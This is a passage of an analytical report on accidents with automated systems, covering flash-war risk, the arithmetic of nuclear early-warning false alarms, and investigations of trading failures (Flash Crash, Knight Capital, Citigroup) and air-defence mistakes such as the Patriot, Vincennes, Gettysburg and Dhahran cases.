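Armed forces may accept this risk because they fear being slower than an enemy. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that competition could push countries to automate even if they were uncomfortable with it, and he doesn't know how anyone could enforce a speed limit on war. He also worries that machines may mishandle deliberately vague orders, such as an instruction to defend the ship without starting a war, which a human officer can make some sense of.

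The comparison with markets has limits, some of which Scharre acknowledges. Missiles and aircraft take time to travel, so he expects an exchange of missiles to last hours and a ground invasion to last at least days, which might give governments time to stop. Cyberattacks are the exception because they can spread in seconds, and defenders will face pressure to let software respond. A flash war therefore seems most plausible between cyber weapons, then between air defences and drones that are already close to each other. Scharre thinks large-scale war too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away.

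### The fear of losing one's weapons first

Nuclear crises were dangerously fast before AI. If a country's missiles are in silos that an enemy could destroy, its leaders have a reason to launch them on warning, before the incoming missiles land. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, they may have only minutes to decide. Leaders whose weapons could survive an attack can wait for proof that the attack is real.

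AI might make nuclear weapons harder to hide, for example by finding mobile launchers in satellite images. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that a country could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, but a rival that fears such an attack may still build more missiles or prepare to launch sooner. Scharre suspects that American technology is part of the reason for China's nuclear build-up.

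Arms control could reduce this fear, but it is getting weaker. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. It adds that inspectors can identify a missile from physical measurements but have no comparable way to check in advance how an AI system will behave.

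### What one alarm means

How worried should a leader be when an early-warning system reports an attack? The base-rate arithmetic used earlier for intrusion detectors, known as Bayes' rule, applies here too. Suppose that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack tonight is p, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

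In peacetime, p might be one in a million, and an alarm would have only a 0.1 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, p might be one in 100, and the same alarm would have a 91 percent chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but they show why false alarms are much more dangerous during a crisis. Engineers can measure the system's false alarm rate in quiet periods, but they can't measure p, which depends on a judgement about the enemy's intentions.

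A second sensor can help a lot. Suppose a radar detects 95 percent of attacks and wrongly reports one on 1 percent of quiet nights. If the radar detects nothing during the crisis, the chance of a real attack falls from 91 to 34 percent. If it detects missiles, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. Both results assume that the sensors make mistakes independently. If the radar display only repeated the satellite's data, its "confirmation" would leave the chance at 91 percent.

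### When better sensing buys time

Scharre also argues for using AI in early warning. Software that combines several sensors could reject more false alarms, and faster processing could leave leaders more of the few minutes available to think. He suggests an AI system designed to generate reasons why an alarm might be false, such as that somebody has loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket. More reliable warning might also discourage an enemy from trying a surprise attack.

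His main doubt is that there are no examples of a modern surprise nuclear attack to train a model on, so developers cannot test whether it would recognise one. Collecting more information doesn't necessarily help. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American attack, but its data were poor because KGB agents had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything.

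Better sensors also change how people respond. Suppose engineers cut false alarms in the earlier example from one night in 1,000 to one in 100,000. In peacetime, an alarm would then have a 9 percent chance of being real, compared with 0.1 percent before. Leaders would have good reason to take each alarm more seriously, including the false ones. The risk of an accidental launch would still fall unless leaders became more than a hundred times as likely to launch after a false alarm.

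The optimists are therefore right if the sensors fail independently, leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning, and their weapons could survive the wait. But the pessimists are right if governments use faster warning to launch sooner, or if a rival facing better surveillance concludes that it must use its weapons or lose them. Both effects can occur together, because one country may feel safer with the same satellites that make another feel threatened.

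Scharre wants all nuclear powers to promise that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the United States and China agreed under Presidents Biden and Xi. Such a promise would rule out a fully automatic launch, but it would not give the person in charge more time to decide.

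## Trading failures and their investigations

Some of the best-documented accidents with automated systems have happened in trading, where regulators can make firms hand over their trading records, e-mails and code. The best known are a crash across American markets in 2010, a software update that cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, and a mistyped order at Citigroup in 2022. Investigators traced all three to fixed rules and human decisions, not to a learned model.

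### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The standard account of what followed is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its timeline at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis.

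The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A person selling by hand might have stopped when the price plunged, but the program had no instruction to do so.

Tying the speed of selling to trading volume usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. Over the previous three days, nearly 6,000 contracts had changed hands in an average minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. In the crash it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

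High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within thousandths of a second, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, according to the official summary reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), and then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume without adding buyers willing to keep the contracts. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls this a "hot potato" effect and explains that the extra volume made the mutual fund company's program sell faster.

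Such buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The price had fallen 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange's automatic circuit breaker then stopped trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter or cancel orders. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. One afternoon of trading is not enough to tell whether the buyers would have come back without the pause.

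Some shares kept falling for longer. Traders had been buying the cheap futures while selling shares, which carried the fall from one market to the other. Many small investors had also left standing orders to sell if a price dropped to a certain level, so each fall triggered more sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

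According to FOW's figures, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The mutual fund company accounted for 35,000 of the sales, so the two sides would have been nearly balanced without it if everyone else had behaved the same way. This rough calculation supports the regulators' emphasis on the company's order. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit", pointing out that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

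Even the details of the order are in dispute. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately. Two researchers found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

### Whether fast traders caused the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's audit trail, which identifies the account behind each trade, to study more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold throughout the day but never held much, and labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders". They based these labels on the three days before the crash, so a trader's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

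These 16 accounts traded in much the same way during the crash as before it. They had never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, including on 6 May. In the minutes before the crash, the big sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than the big buyers bought, far more than the 16 accounts were ever likely to absorb.

Fast traders' normal behaviour could still make a fall worse. They tended to sell in the same second that the price fell, whereas slower market makers tended to buy. Shortly before the pause, fast traders sold 2,000 contracts as the price dropped significantly further, while the slower market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause. In an earlier draft, the researchers wrote that fast traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. The published version avoids causal claims because prices and traders' holdings affect each other, but the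 evidence is consistent with the draft's conclusion.

The joint staff report does not independently confirm this, because it relied partly on an early version of the same study. The trade records also do not show how each program chose its trades. The mutual fund company's 9 percent rule was plainly rule-based automation, but some of the fast traders may have used learned models to forecast prices.

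### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with helping to cause the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which meant placing large orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year.

Sarao's plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. The audit-trail study cannot show whether he did, because it covers only completed trades and a spoofer cancels his orders before they trade. Researchers who later reconstructed the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. They preferred the regulators' original explanation, but warned that any claim about the cause needs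 heavy qualification. Sarao had also spoofed on many other days without a crash, so his orders were at most one of several contributing factors.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure back to 2003, when it stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.

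Power Peg was part of Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped the router once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change did no harm while Power Peg was switched off.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

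From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

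In the 45 minutes the fault lasted, 212 customer orders led Knight to make 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to any control that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's staff were on the loop throughout but did not know what to stop. The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair the router while it was still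 trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The router followed written instructions throughout, and the SEC mentions no learned model. The SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the accident. It also criticised Knight's response to a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule.

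### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

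The trader checked the total, but a data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's banking regulator. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. One of these was a warning for baskets worth more than $100 million, but it could not show the basket's value because market data was missing. Missing data had therefore weakened two checks at once, as in the earlier example of two safeguards that shared a price feed. A last window gave the correct remaining value, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

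| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading program | 284 | $189 billion |
| Never suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The automated limits removed most of the basket, but the sale was kept to $1.4 billion mainly because the trading program sold slowly. It divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice a strange figure on a risk screen and cancel after 14 minutes. A program designed to sell everything immediately could have done far more damage with the same limits.

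Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the sales and the fall coincided, but they were probably connected, given the timing and the spread of the sales across 13 countries.

Citigroup had set its limits badly. The hard block on a single stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 percent. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order.

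The human monitors also failed. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were busy calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had dropped. A separate team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, raised the matter by e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

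The trading program worked as Citigroup expected, and neither the typing error nor the controls that failed to catch it depended on a learned model. The PRA was especially critical because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its controls. In May 2018, Citigroup had lost $2.7 million after its systems sent an exchange an order to buy 2 million shares without the matching order to sell. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total.

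### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Investigators can explain an incident most confidently when a fixed rule failed. The FCA could conclude without a statistical study that a $4 billion limit, like the one in New York, would have stopped a $444 billion order. The Flash Crash is harder to explain because thousands of traders were reacting to one another, and nobody can test whether it would have happened without the mutual fund company's order.

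Like the Tornado inquiry, these investigations cannot show how often such failures happen. Regulators tend to investigate large losses and rarely publish anything about an order that a limit blocked. They described the smaller losses at Knight and Citigroup while explaining bigger ones, so similar losses at other firms may never become public.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The SEC does not say how many messages like the 97 e-mails at Knight had arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. Other firms may have old code on their servers and ineffective limits without ever having an accident. Both firms also settled, so no court tested either account. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings, and Citigroup received a 30 percent discount on its fines.

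Official findings can take years to appear. The SEC published its order on Knight more than 14 months after the failure, and British regulators took two years to publish their findings on Citigroup. If an AI trading system caused a serious loss in 2026, a regulator might not publish findings on it until 2028. The Bank of England's 2025 paper cited no crash caused by autonomous AI, but given these delays, this is only weak evidence that such systems are safe.

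A learned model would also be harder to investigate. The SEC could identify a reused flag and a missing counter, but a neural network that sold at the wrong moment might contain no single faulty instruction.

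## Air and missile defence failures and their investigations

Outside regulators with legal power over Knight Capital and Citigroup investigated those firms, but armed forces usually investigate themselves and black out parts of what they publish. Their inquiries can still be very detailed, and several trace a mistake step by step from the radar to the missile launch. In some cases crews fired on friendly or civilian aircraft because of a false alarm, and in others a real missile or drone got through. In the best-documented cases, investigators have blamed written rules, faulty equipment and human error, but not a learned model.

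### How Patriot's two modes work

A Patriot engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it. According to Hawley, the crew then considers information from other sources, such as whether friendly aircraft are due back, and applies the rules of engagement, which set out when it may fire. The system waits for the crew to finish these checks in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode, where they matter only if the crew completes them in time. In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

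When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot had the mode partly because the logic was available from the Safeguard system, and partly for Cold War emergencies in which commanders might accept a high risk of mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which convinced the Army that it worked. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew had shot one down. The Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

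### The two shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that had been classified as an anti-radiation missile. Commanders then wanted another check before any further launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no launcher would fire until somebody switched it back to "ready".

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

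The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the expected target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the interceptor instead hit a nearby US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

Commanders had introduced the standby rule to prevent a second accident, but under it an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Interactions like this led Perrow to distrust added safety devices, and Hawley calls both shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, arguing that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

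By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war were friendly fire. The term "ballistic missile" is slightly inaccurate here, since the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The proportion, 18 percent, is a poor estimate of how often Patriot makes mistakes, because with so few cases a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The proportion also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and Patriot had made the same two errors, about 2 percent of the engagements would have been friendly fire.

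### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley blames the Army more than the machine. The classification logic was brittle, but operators are supposed to handle the ambiguous cases that such logic gets wrong, and the Army had not prepared them to. Training consisted largely of rote drills that qualified soldiers to join a crew and gave them little practice in questioning the computer, so they too were prone to fail in ambiguous cases. The Army also told crews to trust the system without question, although nobody had shown that it was reliable enough for that. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

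Better training might not be enough. A general asked Hawley how to keep a crew vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley answers that people are very bad at this, and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He wrote in 2017 that crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script.

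The best evidence for Hawley's diagnosis is that he made it in advance. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. However, this account comes from Hawley himself, and the Army did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He also admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

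Hawley wants to keep automatic mode because a crew that had to approve every launch, as in semi-automatic mode, could not cope with a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together. To use invented figures, if 20 missiles arrived over two minutes and a crew needed 15 seconds to decide on each, the crew could deal with only eight, and semi-automatic mode would certainly let missiles through. Automatic mode avoids this delay but might occasionally hit a friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. This is sensible, but crews get little experience of real attacks.

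### Vincennes: correct data, misread

The US Navy's Aegis system combines data from radars and other sensors, displays the resulting tracks to the crew and controls the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter.

Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards them and transmitting a military code. The operator of the identification equipment had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just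 left, because he had not moved the equipment's search window to follow the airliner.

The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and had received warnings about F-14s. The investigators thought that under stress some of the crew had unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby American frigate that was tracking the same aircraft, did not think it was a threat.

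The Vincennes shootdown was therefore a case of human error, and Aegis worked as designed, but its design made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display. Some later analysts suspect that a change of track numbers also misled the crew. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

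The accident also shows the limits of keeping a human in the loop, because a person's decision to approve a launch can only be as good as the reports it is based on. The captain authorised this launch himself, after several minutes of discussion.

### Gettysburg: missing data, trusted anyway

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the ships earlier that night. One missile destroyed the first jet after both airmen had ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation.

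Several ways of recognising friendly aircraft had failed or were unreliable. Gettysburg's IFF equipment had intermittent faults. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that identification failed 11 times a day on average. Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, Air Force Times reports. The cruiser had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

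The failures were more dangerous because the crew did not know about them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

A simple calculation shows why this mattered so much. Suppose that ten of every 11 unidentified aircraft approaching a ship are friendly and one is hostile, and that hostile aircraft never answer an IFF challenge (the numbers are again invented). If the equipment works and only one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is

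1 / (1 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

If a fault makes half of the friendly aircraft appear silent, it is

1 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

The operator sees the same blank on the screen in both cases. An operator who believes the equipment is working has good reason to suspect an attack, but knowing about the fault would be good reason to wait. In the Tornado case the fault was probably in the aircraft rather than the battery, but the battery's crew also treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an attack.

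Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. An officer told investigators that the group had never had time to find out what did not work when its ships operated together. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Somebody then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but it was almost five minutes before the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave the order to cease fire.

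Investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture. This standard is hard to meet, because some of the information was available only in the sense that somebody on the ship or in the strike group had it. The Navy relieved the captain of command about a month later. The admiral in charge of US naval forces in Europe and Africa admitted that he too had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

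Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis, even within the Navy. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members willing to challenge a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, though the investigation itself listed both among the ship's deficiencies. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Someone who read only the official summary would probably attribute the shootdown to poor training and miss a software fault that affected more than one ship.

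### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people. A Patriot battery was running nearby but did not fire because of a timing error, which the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, attributed to rounding.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second since somebody last started it. To convert the count into seconds, it multiplied by 0.1. That number has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut it off after a fixed number of digits. The value it used was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the clock was wrong by

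3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

When Patriot's radar first detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile should be a moment later and searches only a small area around that point, called the range gate. The system continues tracking if the radar finds something there and otherwise discards the detection as false. A Scud travels so fast that an error of 0.34 seconds moved the gate by 687 metres. The radar found nothing in the area it searched, so the system dropped the track.

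An error in the clock need not have caused this, because the prediction depends on the time between two detections, and the same error in both would have cancelled out. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained that when programmers adapted Patriot to fast missiles, they introduced a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The incomplete change made the system worse, because the computer was now comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

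The US Army had two weeks' warning of the Patriot fault before the attack on Dhahran. On 11 February 1991 the Israelis reported that the range gate, the area where the radar looks for its target, had shifted by 20 percent after only eight hours of continuous running. Programmers had a fix ready on 16 February. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was. The General Accounting Office calculated that after about 20 hours the radar would look in the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in a minute or two. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

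The fault was in a fixed rule, but running the system for long periods exposed it. The Army had designed Patriot for a war against the Soviet Union, in which it would move often and run for a few hours at a time. At Dhahran it ran in one place for days. In a one-hour test, the gate would have shifted by only about seven metres, and the system would have passed.

The inquiry explains convincingly why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the soldiers, because Patriot's success against Scuds in that war is disputed. Hawley takes no side but cites the physicist Theodore Postol, who concluded from video recordings that Patriot had usually missed.

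### The drone at Port Shuaiba

The Army knows, or has published, much less about its worst loss in the Iran war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the war, a jet-powered Iranian Shahed drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. No alarm sounded. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m., but a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

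The Army's investigators concluded that neither radar nor any other defensive system had detected the drone. Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with their findings, the drone dived vertically onto the building. Military briefers told families that it had used new technology that was undetectable at the time. Neither statement explains why the sensors missed it. A steep dive might take a drone out of a radar's field of view at the end of its flight, but this one must first have flown to the port.

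Accounts differ on what defences were in place. The Army's report describes "layered" defences against missiles and drones at all US bases in Kuwait. Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the port itself had several drone defence systems. But one soldier told the investigators that he knew of no air defence there, and officers told the Associated Press that the only cover came from a Patriot system near another base, and that the system was poorly suited to shooting down drones.

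These accounts would call for different remedies. If a working sensor detected the drone and the software rejected it, engineers should look at the threshold or the classification rules. If the sensors could not detect a drone of that kind, the Army needs different sensors. If nobody had placed a suitable sensor at the port, commanders made a mistake that has little to do with automation. The report runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blank, and the published parts do not show which account is correct or whether any of the systems used a learned model.

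The investigators recommended no disciplinary action. An official told the Associated Press that the investigators' task was to establish the facts rather than look for wrongdoing (ABC News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, 2026). One of the wounded, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an outside investigation.

### Who shot down the F-15Es?

The next morning, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)).

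Video showed one of the jets spiralling down with damage that looked more like that from a smaller missile fired by another aircraft than from a ground-launched one. Many people took "air defences" to mean missiles fired from the ground, and rumours soon blamed Patriot, which Kuwait operates, or a similar system, as TWZ recounts. The shootdowns of 2003 made these rumours easy to believe.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter, was responsible, citing three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, thought this made sense but could not confirm it independently. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that the suspected pilot fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. These reports are consistent with Central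 Command's original wording, because fighters can be part of a country's air defences.

The latest official description, in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, is no more specific. The list draws on news reports from as late as September 2026, but it still attributes the loss of the three jets to friendly fire and cites Central Command's statement of 2 March. The fighter explanation is therefore likelier, but it rests on unnamed sources and video, not on a published investigation.

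Within the week, the reports about the F/A-18 had undercut any claim from the first days of March that the three jets were lost to a failure of automated missile defence. If those reports are right, automation may still have played a part. The F/A-18 pilot could have received a wrong identification from a ground controller or his own equipment, and it is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and that flying without IFF would not by itself justify an attack.

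### False warnings of nuclear attack

A mistake in an early-warning system could start a nuclear war, even though the system doesn't fire weapons. The best-known false alarms occurred in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and none involved a machine-learning model.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. The screens were showing a simulated attack from a software test, whose data had reached the live warning system.

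On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed missiles launched from Soviet submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles shown then rose and fell without any pattern. Officers at NORAD, the command that had supposedly sent the warning, saw no attack on their own screens, and the sensors had detected nothing. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers eventually found a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. To check that the communication lines worked, NORAD's computers continually sent messages laid out like real warnings but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

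Both false alarms arose between the sensors and the screens, so checking the sensors directly could still show that the alarms were false. The sensors provided the independent second source that the earlier calculation about radar and satellites depends on. Asking another headquarters that received the same corrupted messages would not have helped.

The investigation of American false alarms in this period included a count of the harmless cases, which the other investigations in this field lack. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the warning system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months, about two a week, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Only four led commanders to put bomber and missile crews on higher alert. The procedures for rejecting false alarms evidently worked well. But the United States and the Soviet Union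 were not close to war at the time, and officers who expected an attack might have treated a similar warning very differently.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and relations with the United States were very poor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. This time the detection itself was at fault. Satellites designed to spot the flames of rocket engines had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the software had classified it as launches.

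Petrov could not wait for proof, because ground radars could not detect a missile until it came over the horizon minutes later. He reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. In effect, he judged how likely a real attack was to look like this, which no sensor could measure. A simple rule that treated any confirmed launch as an attack would have led to the opposite conclusion.

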